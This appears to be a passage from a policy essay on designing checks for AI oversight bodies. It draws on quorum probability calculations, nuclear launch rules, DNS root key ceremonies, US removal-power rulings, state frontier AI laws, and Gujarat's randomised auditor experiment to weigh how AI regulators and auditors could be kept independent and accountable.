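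Suppose each of the five has a 5 per cent chance of becoming corrupt in a given year, through a bribe, a threat or personal ambition. If one official held the power alone, the chance of misuse would be 0.05. With n holders and a quorum of k, misuse takes at least k corrupt holders. If they go wrong independently of each other, the binomial formula gives the chance of that:

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n

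Here p is each holder's chance of becoming corrupt, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For three approvals out of five:

1. Exactly three corrupt holders: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.00113
2. Exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.00003
3. All five: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

The total is about 0.0012, or one chance in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single holder.

This result depends heavily on the holders being independent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that one leader replaces all five with loyalists, the chance of misuse rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.021, and about 95 per cent of it comes from the leader. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event that defeats several safeguards at once.

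A quorum also makes it harder to take necessary action, because holders fall ill, resign or don't answer the phone. If each is independently unavailable 10 per cent of the time, a three-of-five rule blocks necessary action about 0.9 per cent of the time, and a five-of-five rule about 41 per cent.

| Approvals needed from five holders | Misuse, if holders are independent | Misuse, with the 2 per cent common cause | Needed action blocked |
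|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.001% |
| Two | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.0012 | 0.021 | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.00003 | 0.020 | 8% |
| Five | 0.0000003 | 0.020 | 41% |

Sharing a power among five board members without a quorum makes misuse over four times as likely as with a single holder, because any one of them can act alone. Requiring four approvals instead of three hardly changes the total risk, but it makes the board more than nine times as likely to fail to act.

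Enlarging the board doesn't help much either. With nine members and a quorum of five, independent misuse almost disappears, but the total risk of misuse stays at 0.020. Halving the leader's chance of replacing everyone lowers it to about 0.011. Once a modest quorum is in place, it is therefore better to work on who can appoint and dismiss members than to add more.

All these probabilities are invented, and 2 per cent may well be too low. In January 2025 President Trump removed all three Democrats from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board at once. Other common causes don't involve a leader. Five honest people can approve a bad order because they all read the same false briefing, and one hacker could control the software they all sign with.

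### Nuclear weapons and the president

The United States divides control over its nuclear weapons among the people who handle them. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* describes a two-person rule, under which at least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

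Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming or launching them without the right code. The crews of land-based missiles, submarines and long-range bombers need a code from outside, which they receive only after the president has authorised an attack. Designers also typically give a modern warhead two safety switches that respond to different electrical signals, so a single flaw shouldn't defeat both.

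Launching land-based missiles involves a vote. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch, even if the other six officers refuse. This low quorum mainly ensures that a few absences or refusals can't block the president's order. It would be a poor defence against corrupt crews, but the codes already provide that defence.

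None of this constrains the president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Missile crews are too junior to judge whether an order is legal, since they receive a short coded message and don't know why the president sent it.

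President Truman took sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons after the Second World War, partly to restrain his generals. But a single decision-maker may be unavailable. In the 1950s President Eisenhower, fearing a surprise attack, gave some commanders advance permission to use the weapons if they could not reach him in time. Until 1968, standing orders required an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson's advisers all recommended changing these orders. Better warning systems and communications helped later presidents withdraw the remaining permissions, the last of which seems to have ended in 1992.

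People today usually defend the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons by citing the need for speed. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. A president who wants to strike first doesn't face that deadline, so Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, sees more hope for limits on first strikes than on retaliation.

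Officials have twice improvised a check on the president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to come to him or the Secretary of State before carrying out a nuclear order. General Mark Milley gave similar advice near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Both men may have acted wisely, but neither had the legal power to stop a launch, and relying on generals to quietly obstruct an elected president is also dangerous.

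Members of Congress have proposed one bill that would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike, and another that would require the Secretary of Defense to certify that the order is valid and legal. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require the Attorney General's certification. Knight-Boyle objects that officials might waste time arguing over whether an attack had already begun, and that unelected people could veto an elected president's decision. Another possible problem is that the president appoints both the Secretary and the Attorney General and can dismiss them, so their approvals are not very independent. Requiring their approval would still slow down a rash order, because finding a compliant replacement takes time and attracts attention.

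AI oversight has much less need for a sole decision-maker, because nobody has to approve a new model within ten minutes. In June 2026, officials took two weeks to decide who could use Mythos 5. A model that is attacking other computers may need to be stopped at once, but one official could order a short pause and a quorum could decide whether to extend it. The power to order the first pause would still need limits, or a hostile official could keep ordering new ones.

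### The keys to the internet's directory

The internet's domain name system converts website names into the numbers that computers use to find each other. A cryptographic signature on its top level, the root zone, lets computers check that nobody has forged the zone's records. Anyone who misused the signing key could therefore help to send people to false websites.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the directory, protects the key with public ceremonies. Its Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) usually holds four a year and lists them in *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Staff use the main key to sign working keys, which then sign the root zone for three months. The main key stays inside devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if somebody tampers with them. Volunteers from the internet community attend, and one of them writes in APNIC's *Signing the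 root in public* (2025) that their presence helps build trust in the system.

The volunteers also hold credentials. ICANN has sites in California and Virginia, each with seven holders, at least three of whom must take part before the devices will sign anything. If each holder were independently unavailable 10 per cent of the time, too few would be available only about 0.02 per cent of the time. But the COVID-19 pandemic kept almost everyone at home. ICANN had to hold ceremonies with its volunteers attending remotely, and in April 2020 it signed nine months of working keys in one session in case the next ceremony was impossible. A common cause can therefore block a needed action as well as permit a forbidden one. Storing approvals in advance solved the problem, but a thief could use stored signatures.

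The ceremony works well partly because the participants have so little to decide. They follow a published script, so anyone watching can see if they depart from it. An AI board would have to judge whether a model was too dangerous, and three members could approve a bad order without breaking any procedure. Board members would at least need the raw test results, for the same reason that both people under the two-person rule must understand the task.

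The two sites could also fail together, since one organisation runs both and both are in the United States. The strongest deterrent to misuse is probably that network operators around the world can see the signatures and stop trusting a key. A similar scheme could protect the chip controls that researchers have proposed, with key holders in several countries signing each update, but a chip's owner may not be able to ignore an update.

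### Terms, staggering and dismissal

Cryptography can make an official's approval necessary, but it can't prevent a leader from replacing the official. Legislatures have traditionally used three rules to prevent that. A fixed term lets a regulator outlast the politician who appointed them. Staggered terms stop one politician from filling every seat at once. Protection from removal allows a leader to dismiss a regulator only for a stated cause, such as neglecting the job.

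The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had five commissioners, staggered seven-year terms and a limit on how many commissioners could come from one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. If nobody left early, five seats would open every seven years, so a president would fill two or three in four years. The Federal Reserve Board, which runs the US central bank, changes more slowly. It has seven members with staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). One seat opens every two years, so a president would normally need eight years to appoint a majority.

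Staggered terms achieve little if the president can dismiss every member, so the law on removal matters most. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, without giving any of the causes the statute required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled for the estate. Nine years earlier it had held that presidents could dismiss officials who carry out the law, but it reasoned that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", closer to that of a court or a legislature. For 90 years Congress relied on this decision when it created independent agencies.

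### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which was not one of the causes for removal listed in the statute. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court.

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises part of it. The Federal Trade Commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the majority considered all of this executive work. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

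As part of the majority's argument for this, Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's view that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". That is a fair objection to any quorum, because if three members of a board wrongly shut down a model, each can blame the other two. Publishing every member's vote, and as many of the reasons as security allows, would solve much of this problem.

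Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan. Kagan had defended strong presidential control of agencies in a 2001 article. Sotomayor pointed out that Congress created the first modern independent agency in 1887 and that the Constitution has no clause about removal. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception.

The Court made that exception on the same day. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. The allegations came from a letter from Bill Pulte, the official whom Trump later chose to run national intelligence temporarily. The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while the case continued, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to reply. It also upheld the rule that presidents need cause to remove a governor, citing the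 independence of the country's first national banks. It did not decide whether the allegations were true or would be sufficient cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains.

For AI oversight, the position is now roughly this:

| Arrangement | Position in US law after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Members of an AI commission that writes rules, decides cases or sues companies | The president can almost certainly dismiss them at will |
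| Federal Reserve governors | The president needs a cause and must give notice and a hearing |
| Members of a body with no executive power | Undecided |
| Officials whom an agency's head appoints | Undecided |
| Fixed and staggered terms | Allowed, but a term no longer prevents dismissal |
| Rules requiring several members to take part or agree | Apparently allowed |

An AI commission could try to claim the Federal Reserve's exception, but it would need to point to a similar institution from the country's early years, and it is hard to think of one. A body that only investigates and publishes has a better chance, because it doesn't enforce anything. The rulings make little difference to the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act as written, because both give their strongest powers to a cabinet secretary, whom the president could always dismiss. But Congress can no longer choose the obvious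 alternative of giving those powers to an independent commission.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests some substitutes. Congress could require a minimum number of members to take part in a decision. It could also require more than a bare majority, so that on a board split between the parties, at least one minority-party member would have to agree. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules like these. They would slow the agency down, as the calculation for a four-of-five rule showed.

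The effect of a voting threshold depends on how the law treats vacancies. Suppose an AI board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to shut down a model. The president dismisses the two opponents and leaves their seats empty. If the law lowers the threshold when seats are empty, the remaining three can shut down any model the president wants shut down. Requiring four votes regardless of vacancies would prevent this, but it would also let a president who dislikes regulation block justified shutdowns by dismissing two members. Congress would have to decide which outcome it feared more. It could reasonably require four votes for a shutdown and fewer for starting an investigation, which does less harm if the board is wrong.

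### A regulator that no single government can dismiss

The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and supervises their largest banks. The members of its executive board serve a single, non-renewable eight-year term, so they don't need to please politicians to be reappointed. No government can dismiss them. The European Union's Court of Justice can remove a member for serious misconduct, but only if the bank asks it to.

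Governors of national central banks also sit on the European Central Bank's main council, and they can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice if their own country removes them. In 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption agency suspended the country's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, during a bribery investigation. The Court of Justice cancelled the suspension in February 2019 because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct. A Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in 2023. The protection worked as intended, but any rule that stops a leader from dismissing an honest critic will sometimes delay the removal of a bad official.

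The European Central Bank's independence has held mainly because its rules are in a treaty, which all 27 member states would have to agree to change. The Federal Reserve's protection survived in court by one vote. An AI regulator could not easily copy the European arrangement, and perhaps shouldn't copy all of it. A central bank has a fairly clear aim, stable prices, and outsiders can see whether it is meeting that aim. Nobody has defined a tolerable level of risk from AI as precisely, so voters would have trouble telling whether an AI regulator they couldn't dismiss was doing its job.

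### State laws as a second layer

Since *Slaughter*, state officials may be the US officials best protected from the president, who can dismiss a federal commissioner but not the attorney general of California. Three large states now have laws on frontier models. New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties of the largest developers |
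|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Broadly similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Several layers of oversight make it less likely that a warning goes unheeded, because any one of them can act on it. Suppose a national regulator and three states each have a 20 per cent chance of ignoring a report about a dangerous model. If they decide independently, the chance that all four ignore it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. But they all depend on the developer for the report. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the developer hides the incident from everybody, the chance that no one acts rises to about 5.2 per cent.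 Adding more states wouldn't reduce the risk of concealment, but protecting the developer's employees when they report an incident might.

Extra layers of oversight are less attractive when each can stop a model by itself. If four authorities each independently have a 5 per cent chance of misusing that power, the chance that at least one does so is about 19 per cent. Governors, like presidents, can hold grudges against companies. It is safer to let states collect reports and bring lawsuits, and let a court decide. Under California's law, for example, the attorney general can sue for penalties, but no state official can hold back a release.

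Many of the duties that companies describe as conflicting merely overlap. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours has met both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. Preparing separate reports costs money, but the laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which can afford the extra paperwork. Smaller companies would have a stronger objection if many states passed broader laws with different definitions.

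Real contradictions are rarer and more serious. After a bypass like the one Amazon's researchers found in June 2026, a national agency might order a developer to keep the method secret while a state demands a report on it. Filing the report confidentially would solve most of that problem, and California already exempts its incident reports from public-records requests. Requirements about what a model may tell its users are harder to reconcile. If one government forbids a kind of answer that another considers the only truthful one, the developer may have to build two models or leave one of the markets.

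In an executive order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws, President Trump claimed that a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms might force models to give false results. The order set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He told officials to draft a national law overriding conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

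An executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes a court ruling, an act of Congress or a federal rule authorized by Congress. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month and that Illinois passed its law the following summer. The threat to broadband funding may have discouraged other states from passing similar laws, even without a court ruling.

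Congress could go much further through preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. The revised FRONTIER Act is milder because it would leave more protective state laws in force.

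Broad preemption would let one vote in Congress remove the whole second layer by overriding the AI laws of every state. If a later president then dismissed the national regulator or told it to do nothing, no state could step in. The trade group CCIA and others who want a single rulebook have a reasonable point about cost. But American courts already set aside a state law when a company can't obey both it and a national one, so Congress doesn't need a broad ban to resolve real contradictions. It could let a single report satisfy every state that asks for the same information, which would remove much of the duplicated work and still leave each state free to sue.

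## Audits, disclosure, courts and expiry dates

Dividing a power among several people helps little if they all rely on the same false report. An independent audit gives them a second source of information. If companies have captured the regulator, an audit can expose dangers that officials would rather ignore. If a political leader is misusing the regulator, a developer with a clean audit has evidence against a shutdown order. Both benefits depend on the auditor telling the truth, but most auditors are chosen and paid by the company they audit.

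### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to get a yearly audit, in most cases from a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they sent each report to the regulator as well as to the plant.

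*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees, roughly $500, for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently inventing some of the readings.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

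1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

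The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year the colleges also re-measured a sample of those plants, without telling the auditors in advance.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share to roughly 5 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

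About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent for air and water pollutants together, but Duflo and colleagues found a clear effect only for water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because plants cut pollution where they expected an honest report to lead to a penalty, and the regulator mostly penalised extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

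For years the regulator ignored the audits. Manufacturers went to court to end the programme, complaining that nobody used the reports. In 2010 the High Court kept the audit programme and ordered the regulator to act on the results, so that the data did not "collect dust in the archives" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016). Even perfect audits would not restrain a captured regulator if it alone received them.

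The researchers tested the four changes together and can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise that comparison. Over a longer period, the colleges might also have started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and each plant pays a fixed price. The plant still pays, but it has much less influence because it can't choose its auditor or bargain over the fee.

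### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks and companies selling the debt usually chose and paid the agency that rated it. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and that it later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

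Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to payment as a cause. In the first, an agency's internal monitoring staff judged complex debt more accurately than its business-minded ratings staff did, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The second compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by debt issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Payment wasn't the only cause, because many people who had no ratings to sell also failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices.

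In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign a credit rating agency to certain new securities, a system close to Gujarat's. The final law required only a study, and regulators never adopted the idea. Three agencies with long reputations to protect dominated the ratings market, so the prestige of a few well-known AI auditors would not be much of a safeguard either.

### Who would audit the AI developers?

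On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they later agreed to. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

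The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so it isn't clear what the auditors will measure at first. This arrangement is still faster than waiting for Congress, but it is close to the system that failed in Gujarat, without the threat of losing a certificate.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. The first is a yearly check that a developer follows its own safety framework, required if the developer spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million in the past three years. The developer would choose and pay the auditor but could not tie the payment to the results, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other.

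Developers that spent at least $10 billion and earned over $5 billion would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. The organisation would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

Sending reports to both at once stops a developer from burying a bad result, but Gujarat's auditors also reported directly to the regulator and still lied. The bill's stronger protection is that an auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives auditors a reason to be strict, and possibly to list every danger they can imagine. But the bill would make them immune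 from lawsuits unless their wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. Some immunity is reasonable, because few firms would audit catastrophic risks if one mistake could bankrupt them.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, an earlier bill by some of the same legislators, CAISI would license the auditors. Developers with over $500 million in revenue would have to hire one of them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The draft would also formally authorise CAISI, which FedScoop notes Congress has never done. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported in June that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass.

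When Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, the developers will presumably hire the auditors themselves.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wants the government to oversee laboratories instead of approving individual models. Under his June 2026 proposal, which SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises, private auditors would check each laboratory against its own published safety framework and examine how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. The government would only certify the auditors, as it does accountants. This would take release decisions away from politicians. Ball also warns, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that "every week of delay" uses up the few months in which a laboratory can recover its costs through sales. He was about to join OpenAI, which would benefit from faster releases, though he said the views were his own.

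| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Hardly anyone | Plant, or the regulator by removing the certificate |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central pool | Engineering colleges | Only the regulator |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Nobody named | Company |
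| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Nobody routinely | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Commerce Department, if it chooses | Developer, or the department by revoking the licence |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | CAISI | Developer, or CAISI by revoking the licence |
| Illinois | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Unsettled | Presumably the developer |
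| Ball's proposal | Presumably the laboratory | Presumably the laboratory | The government, when it certifies | Presumably the laboratory, or the government by removing the certificate |

None of the AI plans takes the choice of auditor away from the company.

Under Ball's plan, a laboratory could also write itself an easy framework and pass. In the comment thread *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical*, a reader notes that Ball concedes this and expects practice to improve with experience. The reader suggests that auditors also ask for a record of the profitable things a laboratory chose not to do for safety reasons, because meeting an easy framework wouldn't produce one. A company could stage a few such sacrifices, but it is still a good question for an auditor to ask. The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem more directly by setting minimum requirements for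 frameworks and having auditors judge whether each framework is adequate.

Auditors also need access and skill. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI don't draw extensively on companies' private information, whereas audits in older industries do. The FRONTIER Act's rule on unredacted records would improve access, but skill is harder to legislate for. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market that attracts engineers and other specialists. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder, guesses that the country has at most about 500 top researchers and doubts that they would leave the laboratories to audit them. Auditors need enough skill to recognize when a test is too easy, though they don't have to be able to invent a frontier model.

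### Applying Gujarat's lesson

Congress could copy most of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay fees into a common pool, and a public draw would assign each developer a licensed auditor. The FRONTIER Act already has the Commerce Department collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them. Auditors need time to learn how a laboratory works, so each assignment might last two or three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated businesses.

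Auditors have to be assigned at random. If an official chose them, a political leader could have the harshest one sent to a critic and the most lenient to an ally. Some risk of political influence remains if auditors are licensed, because they may try to please whoever can revoke their licence.

Re-checking has to be more frequent for AI audits than it was for pollution audits in Gujarat. If a firm there falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of a re-check, the chance that none is checked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. At the same rate, an AI auditor with one client and two reports a year would have a 64 per cent chance of avoiding any re-check that year. Because there are so few very large developers, the government could afford to repeat the most important tests from every report. It would need the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, and it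 should expect some honest disagreement because AI testing has no equivalent of a standard pollution reading.

### De Mooy's five questions

Audits mostly watch the companies. To watch the regulator, outsiders need to know its rules and its decisions. De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about any review of models before release:

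1. **What is covered?** The government should publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the way officials decide. A developer should be able to predict the answer before it finishes training a model.
2. **How long can the review last?** There should be a maximum period and a fixed list of possible outcomes, each with written reasons.
3. **Who gets access?** Organisations that want a model early should be able to read the criteria.
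4. **How can a developer appeal?** It should get a written explanation, a stated way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority.
5. **What does the public learn?** At a minimum, it should get yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction.

The government responds that some thresholds have to stay classified. De Mooy accepts secrecy for detailed test methods and technical findings, but not for the existence, length or outcome of a review.

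The drawback of publishing a threshold is that companies will aim just below it, much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just under the pollution limit. De Mooy notes that a developer can stay under a compute threshold by using more efficient methods, or by improving a model after its main training with little extra compute. She would use a public threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

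A secret threshold has a different weakness, because officials could lower it to catch a critic without outsiders knowing. Officials could prevent this by giving the classified document containing the threshold to a congressional committee in advance and publishing the document's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The committee could later confirm that officials had applied the original threshold.

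Publication rules can also fail through redaction. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish their verification reports but could remove trade secrets and security details. A state attorney general could object that a developer had removed too much, but the Under Secretary of Commerce would decide the dispute. The Commerce Department's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If the developer and the Under Secretary both wanted to hide something, they probably could.

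De Mooy would therefore require the reviewing body to notify an inspector general or Congress if it failed to report. After repeated failures, Congress would have to vote again on the body's powers. This is a good idea, as long as somebody outside the body can start the process.

### Whistleblowers and inspectors general

Some abuses will never appear in a report, and only an insider can reveal them. The draft Great American AI Act would forbid AI companies from retaliating against staff and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. Someone who lost a job in retaliation could get it back, along with compensation and double the lost pay. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such protection, although it would let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially.

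The draft's protection has two gaps. An employee who reported only that a model was dangerous might not qualify, because a model can be dangerous without breaking a federal AI law. The protection also covers employees of AI companies but not employees of the regulator. If a minister's aide told a government tester to fail Halden's model, the tester would have to rely on the general laws for federal employees. For several months in 2025, the board that hears many of their retaliation cases had too few members to decide appeals.

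Staff at the National Security Agency, which leads the classified testing of models, have a separate route for urgent concerns, through an inspector general who passes them to Congress via the head of the agency. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but the inspector general told the congressional committees that it existed, and they soon obtained it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April, which gave the next one a reason to hesitate before doing the same.

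Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct from inside a department and report to both its head and Congress. Their offices investigated the gifts to offshore drilling inspectors and the FBI's searches. An inspector general at the Commerce Department could read the messages behind the June order against Anthropic without waiting for a lawsuit.

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

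The notice rule therefore does little more than give Congress time to object. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may not be able to give inspectors general much stronger protection. But it could require each office to send it a list of open investigations every few months, so that a dismissal couldn't end one without Congress noticing.

### What judges will and won't review

American judges usually defer to the government on national security, accepting officials' predictions of danger even if they might have judged the evidence differently. Officials have secret information and experience that judges lack, and wrongly lifting a restriction could lead to deaths. The majority that upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic gave the department considerable deference.

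Statutes can narrow review further. The Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of agencies. A challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they acted unreasonably.

Courts can still require fair procedure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site. An appeals court held in 2014 that it could not review his security judgment, but that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. De Mooy asks for something similar in her fourth question.

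Judges can also reject a false reason for a government decision. In 2019 the US Supreme Court kept a citizenship question off the census because the Commerce Secretary's explanation did not match the evidence of how he made the decision. The challengers could show this only because the department had kept emails and memos. When officials make a request by phone, a judge has much less to examine.

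Speed is a bigger problem for AI developers than deference. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would go roughly like this:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing.
3. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
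4. The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision, or 45 days after it began, whichever comes first.
5. If the Secretary issues a final order before then, the developer can go to court. The judge can set the order aside only if it is unlawful or arbitrary.

Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one existed. A Secretary could therefore let an order lapse after 45 days and never face ordinary court review. A 45-day shutdown would cost Halden about $130 million, at $20 million a week. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. That exception might not cover a developer who accepts the law but says the Secretary used it to punish criticism, which is the claim that matters most for political misuse. Congress could fix this by letting a judge hear such a claim within a few days and examine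 any secret evidence in private.

The same section contains a strong safeguard, because it would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action with that purpose or effect would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This seems broad enough to cover informal requests like the one to OpenAI in June. But officials could give a different reason, such as a risk to military supplies, and a developer that needs their goodwill might not want to sue.

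### When time runs out

A review deadline can protect a developer without a lawsuit if the rules set a default outcome for when it passes. De Mooy proposes that a model be released automatically when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. This would stop officials from punishing a company just by doing nothing.

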